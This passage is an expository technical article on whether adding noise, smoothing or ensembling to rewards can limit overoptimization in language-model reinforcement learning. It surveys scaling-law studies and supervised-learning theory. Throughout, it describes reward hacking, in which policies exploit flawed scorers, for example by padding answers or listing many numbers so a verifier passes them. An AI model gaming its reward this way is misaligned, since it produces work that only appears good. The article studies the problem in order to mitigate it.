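# Can deliberate reward noise or smoothing curb overoptimization in language model reinforcement learning?

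## What is overoptimization, and where can noise enter?

Overoptimization happens when training keeps raising a system's score while its performance on the task the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. It is a persistent problem for language models because developers finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. That number, the *proxy reward*, stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers want and usually cannot compute. Where the two differ, the model can raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, states the general pattern that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

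Overoptimization looks similar to overfitting in supervised learning, where a model learns from fixed examples with known answers. Adding a little noise or blurring during training sometimes helps with overfitting. This suggests making the reward in reinforcement learning random, smoothing it, or averaging several rewards, so that the model has a less exact target to exploit. Whether that can work depends on where in the training loop the noise is added and what kind of error the reward contains.

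### The training loop

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. In each round of training, the trainer draws a prompt, the policy generates several responses to it, and a scorer assigns each response a reward. The algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than some baseline. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. This process repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

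The scorer is usually a *verifier* or a *reward model*. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier, a program or model that marks a response correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI preferences to score any response.

Reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

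$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens in the right direction. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that practitioners mostly make a single pass over the preference data, to avoid overfitting. The data sets are small next to what follows. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later RLHF, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model. During reinforcement learning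 the reward model then has to score a stream of responses that no annotator ever saw.

The update itself is a policy gradient. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $A$ for the advantage, the direction of change is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the advantage determines how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The average is over responses sampled from the policy, so a response the policy never samples has no influence, however wrong its score would have been.

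Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced and which is common in RLVR, compares a response with its siblings. For $G$ responses to one prompt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the policy generates eight solutions to a problem and the verifier passes two, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing solution then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage rises to about 2.65. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight solutions get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy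 has nothing to learn from them.

RLHF normally adds a restraint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and a *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

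Here $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential is where reward errors get expensive. If the scorer overrates one response by $\varepsilon$, the optimal policy inflates that response's probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ relative to responses with correct scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of half a point means a factor of about 148. Many RLVR systems, according to Lambert, have switched the KL penalty off altogether.

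### Measuring the turn

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of overoptimization. Finding when true reward starts to fall requires an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or *gold*, reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

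They optimized with both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that uses an extra network to estimate the baseline. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL distance from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the natural unit of information) for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

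In both cases gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward went on climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

(The $\beta$ in these curves is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient above.) Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at four times the peak's KL distance all the gains are gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held at 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit after the fact. Larger reward models had a smaller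 $\beta$. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL distance.

Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty did not change how much gold reward the policy had at a given KL distance. The penalty made training settle earlier along the same curve, much as stopping early would have, and left a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. Lambert's textbook states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, but gives no experiment to support this. I would have guessed the same as Lambert, but the measurement favours Gao and colleagues, who add that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Later theory suggests that the kind of reward error also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa et al. (2024) proved that when very large reward errors are sufficiently rare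 (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the model they started from. The reward models Kwa et al. examined looked light-tailed.

The hump also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. They found the same rise and fall in win rates judged by GPT-4, and with loose KL budgets, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results too, but a plain quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence supports the general shape more strongly than the exact formula.

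Gao and colleagues (2022) varied the amount of preference data and saw that more of it helped, but they found no clean law for how the safe distance depends on it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a law in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

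Their argument treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and puts two limits on the gain. A policy within KL distance $K$ of a reference chosen without knowledge of the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others, so the gain also cannot exceed the expected best of $2M$ draws, which grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The lower limit applies, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about twice the KL distance and brings a gain about 40 per cent larger.

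The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, over that same range of data. The law explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in peak gold reward. It still held, with a slightly looser fit, when random draws had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, plain $\log M$ fitted almost exactly as well, so those results are better evidence of slow growth than of a square root. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses rather than training policies. The law describes only the height of the peak, so the older curves are still needed to describe the decline after it.

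### Random, systematic and exploitable error

"The reward is noisy" can mean several things, and the case for adding noise depends on distinguishing them. A verifier that marks arithmetic problems can illustrate the differences.

*Random noise* is error that is drawn anew at each scoring and can depend on the response only through its true reward. For example, the verifier might flip its verdict one time in ten, whatever the solution, so the same solution submitted twice might pass once and fail once.

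*Systematic error* is tied to some property of the prompt or response, so it recurs. Suppose the verifier cannot parse fractions and fails every correct answer written as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Averaging repeated scores would not remove this error. This particular error does little damage, because it rewards no wrong answer and the policy can learn to write decimals.

*Exploitable error* is systematic error in the policy's favour that the policy can learn to trigger. If the verifier passes any response that contains the right number, a response listing every integer up to 1,000 will pass on many problems. Real examples include the optimized policies Gao and colleagues mention, which wrote very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026)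 also addresses excessive focus on format under rule-based maths rewards and policies that hack a language model acting as judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly lists noisy annotations separately from systematic biases such as length or style.

Whether a scoring error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the scorer. The policy has to produce outputs that exploit the error at least occasionally before the gradient can reinforce them, so an error that is harmless with a weak policy may become harmful with a strong one.

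Gao and colleagues worked out what one would see if independent noise were the whole story. Let the proxy score be the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then the gold reward to expect from a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

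If signal and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward. The fraction shrinks as noise grows but never turns negative, so selecting harder on the proxy always increases gold reward. The measured curves turned downward, so something other than well-behaved independent noise was at work. The researchers mainly suspect that optimization pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths beyond those in the data.

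### Where noise or smoothing can go in

The loop already contains randomness, since the policy samples its responses, and practitioners mostly try to cut down on more. Lambert describes running judge models at a sampling temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from their output, as a common trick to steady their ratings. Deliberate noise goes against that habit, and there are five places to put it:

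- The preference labels. A trainer can flip some of them at random, or soften the targets from 1 and 0 to, say, 0.9 and 0.1, which is *label smoothing*.
- The score, after the reward model or verifier has produced it and before the algorithm computes advantages. The trainer adds a random number, or flips a verifier's mark with some probability.
- The set of reward models. Instead of one there can be an *ensemble*, with the trainer averaging the scores or drawing one member at random.
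- Selection among samples. Best-of-n always takes the top score. A softer rule picks each response with a probability that rises with its score.
- The policy's parameters. Training can disturb them slightly, or favour a *flat optimum*, a solution whose score changes little under such disturbance.

Score noise and label noise differ in how long the randomness lasts. Score noise is fresh each time, so a response that gets lucky once will probably not be lucky again. A preference label is flipped at random only once, before the reward model trains on it. Any mistake the reward model learns from that label is the same at every scoring, so label noise can become systematic error.

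The hope that noise or smoothing could curb overoptimization starts from its resemblance to overfitting. Lambert is wary of the comparison because an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, which was the wrong task. Gao and colleagues see the two as more closely related, since overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A blog post, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), separates "high complexity" hacks, in which a policy learns a very specific sequence of actions that happens to maximize reward, from "low complexity" hacks, which are general strategies that work across many tasks. It likens only the high-complexity hacks to overfitting, and it places the hacking now seen in frontier models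 in the low-complexity class.

The argument for using noise against the high-complexity kind is that a policy can fit the fine detail of a flawed reward only if training can detect small differences in score. Suppose a real improvement in quality is worth one point, the next refinement of an exploit is worth 0.02, and the trainer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score. The better response would still score higher about 92 per cent of the time, but the more refined exploit would score higher only about 51 per cent of the time. Because a training run has a finite number of samples, it may well end before such a weak signal has a meaningful effect on the policy.

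The same post also argues that current methods treat one reward function as certain, even though its designers are deeply unsure of it for most of what a model might do. On this view, adding noise is a crude way to restore some of that uncertainty. If noise helps as hoped, it should raise the peak of the gold-reward curve. The KL penalty failed to do this in the 2022 experiments and only stopped the policy at an earlier point on the curve.

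## What does supervised learning teach about noise and smoothing?

In supervised learning, noise and smoothing can improve a model through several well-understood mechanisms, some of which resemble a noisy reward much more closely than others. Noise added to a network's inputs penalizes steep functions. Noise in the answers it has to predict mostly averages out, but it also slowly influences which solution training settles into. Noise in the scores of a heavily reused test set limits how far anyone can tune a model to that test.

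### Noise on inputs and noise on targets

Suppose a network computes $f(x)$ and has to predict a target $t$. At every training step, the trainer adds to $x$ a small random number $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, drawn anew each time. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to the squared error. For small $\xi$ the output is

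$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 f''(x)$$

Now put this into the squared error and average over $\xi$. Terms with a single $\xi$ vanish and $\xi^2$ averages to $s^2$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-t)^2 + s^2 f'(x)^2 + s^2\,(f(x)-t)\,f''(x)$$

The last term is negligible at the minimum. A flexible network with plenty of data predicts the average target for each $x$ to within an amount of order $s^2$, so the last term, averaged over the targets, is of order $s^4$. This leaves the ordinary error plus $s^2 f'(x)^2$, a penalty on the squared slope. With many inputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes in every input direction.

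This explains why input noise counters overfitting. For a ripple of fixed height, the squared slope grows with the square of the frequency, so a ripple ten times as fine incurs a hundred times the penalty. Bending the curve through every data point takes fine ripples, so the penalty favors a curve that follows the broad trend. The equivalence holds only for small noise, because the derivation drops the higher powers of $\xi$.

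Noise on the target works out differently. Add to $t$ an independent random number $z$ with mean zero and variance $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t-z)^2\big] = (f(x)-t)^2 + v$$

The extra $v$ is the same for every network, so the best network doesn't change. The noise makes training more erratic but does not favor smoother functions. *Quantum machine learning* (2017), a review that covers classical uses of noise, describes early experiments that fit this. In these experiments, An (1996) added noise to inputs, outputs, weights and weight updates, and found that input noise, and sometimes weight noise, could improve generalization.

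A random number added to a reward corresponds to $z$, not $\xi$, because it changes the score of a response without changing the response itself. The best-known argument for training with noise therefore does not cover the simplest version of the proposal, and one would expect reward noise to average out of the policy update as well.

### Label smoothing

The cancellation depends on the noise having mean zero, and random label flips do not. If the correct target is 1 and it flips to 0 one time in ten, the average target is 0.9. Label smoothing puts that average into the training data directly. With $K$ classes, $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and $y_k = 0$ for the others, the smoothed target is

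$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has a target of 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is linear in the targets, so smoothing gives the same expected loss as replacing each label with a random class with probability $\alpha$, with a new draw at every step.

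With hard targets of 1 and 0, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's raw score, or *logit*, rises further above the others. Smoothing the targets limits overconfidence because the loss is then lowest at a specific gap between the logits, $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ in this example, and increases if the gap grows beyond that.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured how label smoothing affects calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Smoothing cut this error from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-German translation. Accuracy barely changed on the image tasks. Rescaling all the logits by a single number after ordinary training calibrated the models slightly better than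 smoothing in all three cases.

Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher in *distillation*, where a student network trains on a teacher's output probabilities. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard targets and dropout (random deletion of units during training) had a test error of 0.67 per cent, and its student 0.74 per cent. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59 per cent, but its student had a higher one, 0.91 per cent. Because the teachers also differed in dropout, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, they varied only the smoothing, and students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

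Their explanation is that smoothing pushes every wrong class towards the same score. A teacher trained on hard targets gives different pictures of a poodle different scores for the wrong classes, and the student learns from those differences. Smoothing draws the teacher's representations of each class into a tight cluster, which removes most of the differences. RLHF resembles distillation because the policy learns from the reward model's graded scores, not just from which of two responses it ranks higher. A more accurate reward model could therefore be a worse teacher. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the finding, arguing that the benefits of smoothing a teacher generally outweigh the lost information.

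Label smoothing can improve accuracy when some training labels are wrong. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, gave 20 per cent of the training images a random label before training and tested on clean data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a small network's accuracy rose from 57.1 to 60.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best smoothing setting raised accuracy from 70.9 to 71.6 per cent, but heavy smoothing ($\alpha = 0.6$) left it slightly below 70.9 per cent.

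This is surprising, because smoothing amounts to injecting more of the same noise. Lukasik and colleagues explain it as shrinkage. In a linear model with squared loss and centred data, smoothing multiplies every weight by $1-\alpha$, and more generally it adds a penalty that pulls the outputs towards uniform. This makes isolated wrong labels harder to fit. On the mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2 increased the share the network assigned to their true class from 40 to 53 per cent and reduced the share it assigned to their wrong label from 18 to 8 per cent. With noisy labels, smoothing the teacher also helped the student.

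Human preference labels are noisy, so these results are probably a better guide to reward models than the clean-data results on distillation. But *To Smooth or Not?* (2022) found that the advantage of smoothing vanishes at high noise rates. And on ImageNet, a method whose loss accounted for how the labels had been randomly flipped reached 73.4 per cent accuracy, well ahead of smoothing.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, later found a problem that average accuracy and calibration do not show. They studied image classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, training them from scratch and changing only $\alpha$ between runs. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy over all images, but it consistently worsened the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and stronger smoothing did more damage.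 When they allowed only 1 per cent error among accepted answers on ImageNet, the smoothed models could accept almost nothing.

The cause is visible in the gradient. For each logit, the gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the target. Let $P_{\mathrm{error}}$ be the chance that the model's top prediction is wrong. Compared with hard targets, smoothing then pushes the top logit down by an extra amount that averages

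$$\alpha\Big(1 - P_{\mathrm{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the extra push toward lower confidence is about 0.10 for a prediction that is always right and about 0.05 for one that is wrong half the time. Smoothing therefore lowers the model's confidence most on the predictions that are most likely to be right. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly by confidence, but real networks fit some regions better than others. Xia and colleagues could undo most of the damage by normalizing the logits after training. This matters for reward models because they are used mainly for ranking, and optimization relies mostly on the top of that ranking.

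### Fresh label noise and flat solutions

Zero-mean noise on the targets does not change the best achievable loss. But a large network can usually fit its training data exactly in many ways, and fresh noise affects which of these solutions training reaches.

A model with two parameters, $f = ab$, and a single target of 1 is enough to show this. The settings $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both fit perfectly. They differ in how sensitive the output is to small changes in the parameters. The squared length of the gradient of $f$ is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 in one case and about 100 in the other, so $(1,1)$ is much the flatter solution. At each step the trainer adds a fresh random $\epsilon$, either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to the target and takes a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$. Writing $r = ab - 1 - \epsilon$ for the current error, the updates are

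$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, r\, b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta\, r\, a$$

Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$a^2 - b^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta^2 r^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

Without noise, $r = 0$ at a perfect fit, so a model that starts at $(10, 0.1)$ stays there. Noise keeps $r$ from settling at zero, so the imbalance between $a$ and $b$ keeps shrinking and the model drifts towards $(1,1)$. The imbalance shrinks slowly, by about one part in ten thousand per step when $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$.

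Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared loss. Among parameter settings $\theta$ with zero training error, the only ones that attract the noisy dynamics are local minima of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i,\theta)\big\|^2$$

which in the small example is just $a^2+b^2$. In one of their tests a model had to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of low rank from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error without noise stayed high, while with noise it also went to zero, but much later.

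Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from the neighbourhood of one solution to the longer path of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating on small random batches, behaves under label noise as if it were minimizing

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 L(\theta)$$

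where $L$ is the training loss, $B$ the batch size and $\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 L$ the total curvature of the loss (the approximation is for small learning rates). The noise keeps the parameters jittering around their current position, with a variance of about $\lambda/2$ in each direction that the data constrain. Where the loss is sharply curved, the jitter raises the average loss by half the curvature times that variance, which gives the factor of one quarter. Descending this average loss leads to flatter ground.

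They also tried it on a real network, a CIFAR-10 classifier started from two deliberately poor solutions. Both solutions fitted the training set perfectly but scored only 76 and 48 per cent on test images. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either one, because its gradients vanish at a perfect fit. When each label had a one-in-five chance of being flipped at random at every step, the network escaped from both. It matched the ordinary SGD baseline from the better start and came within 1 per cent of it from the worse one.

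The theory assumes a smooth model that can fit all the data, a start near such a fit, and a learning rate below a limit set by the sharpest curvature. It guarantees only that training passes close to a stationary point of the combined objective, not its global minimum. The model's output must also depend nonlinearly on its parameters. In linear regression, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is the input $x$ whatever the parameters are, so noise does not favor one solution over another. Blanc and colleagues also found no effect in networks with a single trainable layer of rectified linear units.

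The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared label noise with Gaussian noise added directly to the parameter updates. For a network trained with large batches on CIFAR-100, label noise improved validation results by about 15 per cent, and well-tuned Gaussian noise by about 2 per cent. Label noise reaches the parameters through the gradient of the network's output, $\nabla_\theta f$, so it is weaker where the output is less sensitive to the parameters, and the parameters tend to drift towards those regions. Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere, so it does not cause this drift. In a simplified model with far more parameters than data, HaoChen and colleagues proved that label noise recovers the true sparse solution, while Gaussian noise does not settle into a stable distribution.

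### Wrong labels that stay wrong

All these effects depend on drawing the noise again at every step. If the trainer draws it only once, a network can fit it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. An Inception network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8 per cent on the test set, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, the same kind of network fitted 95 per cent of more than a million random labels, and about 90 per cent with the usual regularizers turned on. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels.

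Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the labels being "fixed and consistent across epochs", an epoch being one pass through the data. A network can learn a wrong answer for a picture if the answer is the same on every pass. If the answer changes at random between passes, the network can learn only its average. Blanc and colleagues give an equivalent of fresh noise in which the data set contains two copies of every example, one with the target raised by $\delta$ and the other with it lowered by $\delta$. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients never decay to zero.

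Networks do not always memorize wrong labels. Even without smoothing, the small network in the experiments by Lukasik and colleagues matched only 18 per cent of the wrong CIFAR-100 labels. Zhang's networks needed several passes before they began to fit random labels, and reward models usually get a single pass over their preference data. Memorizing individual comparisons is therefore probably not a reward model's main failing. In a single pass, a reward model can still easily learn mistakes that many comparisons share, such as a general preference for longer answers.

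To the policy, a reward model's systematic errors are like Zhang's fixed labels, and adding fresh noise does not change this. If a bad response should score 0 and the reward model gives it 1, zero-mean noise makes the score vary from one draw to the next, but the average is still 1, and over a long run the policy learns from the average.

### Noise in the answers of a reused test set

Adding noise to a score provably limits overfitting to that score in one setting, the repeated use of a held-out test set. The test set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy the first time someone uses it, but after many rounds of testing and adjusting, the model starts to fit chance patterns in that sample.

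The effect can be large. Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples whose labels are coin flips, so no predictor can be expected to beat 50 per cent on new data. Someone submits 400 random predictors, reverses the answers of those that score below half, and combines all 400 by majority vote. The combination will score about 69 per cent on the test set but still 50 per cent on new data, because each predictor's score revealed a little about the test labels and the vote combined that information.

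Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to limit the leak. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the test set only through the algorithm. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new model, it does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the test set.
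2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.01, say, plus a small random number), it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average plus random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The proof uses differential privacy, a property that bounds how much any single example can affect the answers. If no example has much influence, the analyst cannot learn the sample's peculiarities and so cannot fit them. With $n$ test examples, the algorithm can handle a number of queries exponential in $n$, provided the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, identifies this quadratic limit as a weakness.

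Withholding answers provides much of the protection, and the noise provides the rest. The guarantee, as proven, also requires a large test set, with about 1.7 million examples for 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. Less data seems to be enough in practice, since reused benchmarks showed less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts in several studies cited by *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026).

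That paper is also the closest to an application in reinforcement learning, since no published work seems to put a reward model behind a mechanism like Thresholdout. It deals with AI agents that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and test them on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, returns only a decision on each proposal and spreads the allowed chance of error over every possible history of decisions.

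### What has to hold in reinforcement learning

The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so the risk is fitting chance patterns in a finite sample. Some of a reward model's error comes from this kind of overfitting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that reward models can overfit like any other model trained on data. Smoothing the preference labels or training with noisy inputs may reduce this error, for the same reasons as in image classification.

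The policy then changes which responses the reward model has to score. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain style by two points, and the style makes up 0.1 per cent of its training data. The average error from this source is 0.002 points, which would hardly show up on an ordinary test set. If reinforcement learning raises the style's share to half of all responses, the average error rises to one point. The survey calls the gap between preference data and the current policy's output a major bottleneck.

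Bishop's slope penalty has this problem because it is an average over the training inputs. It does little to restrain the reward model where there were no examples, which is where a strongly optimized policy may end up. It also corrects only steep errors. If a reward model adds a thousandth of a point per word, its slope is very gentle, but a thousand extra words still earn a full point. Because words are discrete, a trainer also has to add the noise to their numerical representations rather than to the words themselves.

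For label smoothing to carry over to reward modeling, label mistakes should be roughly symmetric and independent of the response. An annotator's random slips meet these conditions. But if most annotators prefer confident answers to correct ones, smoothing makes the reward model less sure of that preference without reversing it. Given enough steps, a policy under light KL regularization can still optimize for the weakened preference.

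The drift towards flat solutions depends on a fixed data set that the model fits perfectly while the noise continues to act. Reinforcement learning mostly lacks this, because a policy generates new data at every step and usually still has reward to gain. A weak preference for flatness also matters mainly when many solutions have the same training loss. An exploit scores higher than an honest answer under the proxy reward, so the preference would have to be strong enough to outweigh the difference. Even then, it would help only if the exploit were the sharper solution, and a general habit such as padding every answer may be very flat. Methods that penalize sharpness explicitly, such as gradient regularization, can push harder towards flat solutions, but they also assume that exploits are sharper.

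The reusable holdout could help a developer choose among saved versions of a policy. Its guarantee requires independent examples from a fixed distribution, and the prompts can stay fixed even though the policy's responses keep changing. If the developer holds out a random sample of prompts and treats each saved version as a query, the average score over those prompts is the kind of quantity Thresholdout protects. It could guard against picking a version that happened to do well on those prompts. The guarantee would cover whatever scorer the developer used, so with the proxy reward it would reliably estimate the average proxy reward, including any reward gained through exploits. To detect overoptimization, people or a more trustworthy checker would have to score the responses to the held-out prompts.

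## What does random reward noise do to the policy update?

Adding random noise to the score leaves the average policy update unchanged but makes individual updates more erratic. Randomly flipping a verifier's labels also shrinks the average update, which has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. However, group normalization, as in GRPO, can turn a tiny amount of noise into a full-sized update. Neither score noise nor label flipping specifically targets exploits.

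### Noise added to the score

Suppose the trainer adds to each reward $r(x,y)$ a fresh random number $\epsilon$ that has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and does not depend on the response. Leaving out normalization for now, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\epsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}[\epsilon]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

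The noise term splits into a product because $\epsilon$ is independent of the response, and it vanishes because $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]=0$. What remains of the noise is extra variance. For a single response it equals

$$\sigma^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]$$

and averaging over $N$ responses divides it by $N$. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, prove both results for a method that adds small random numbers to a verifier's marks.

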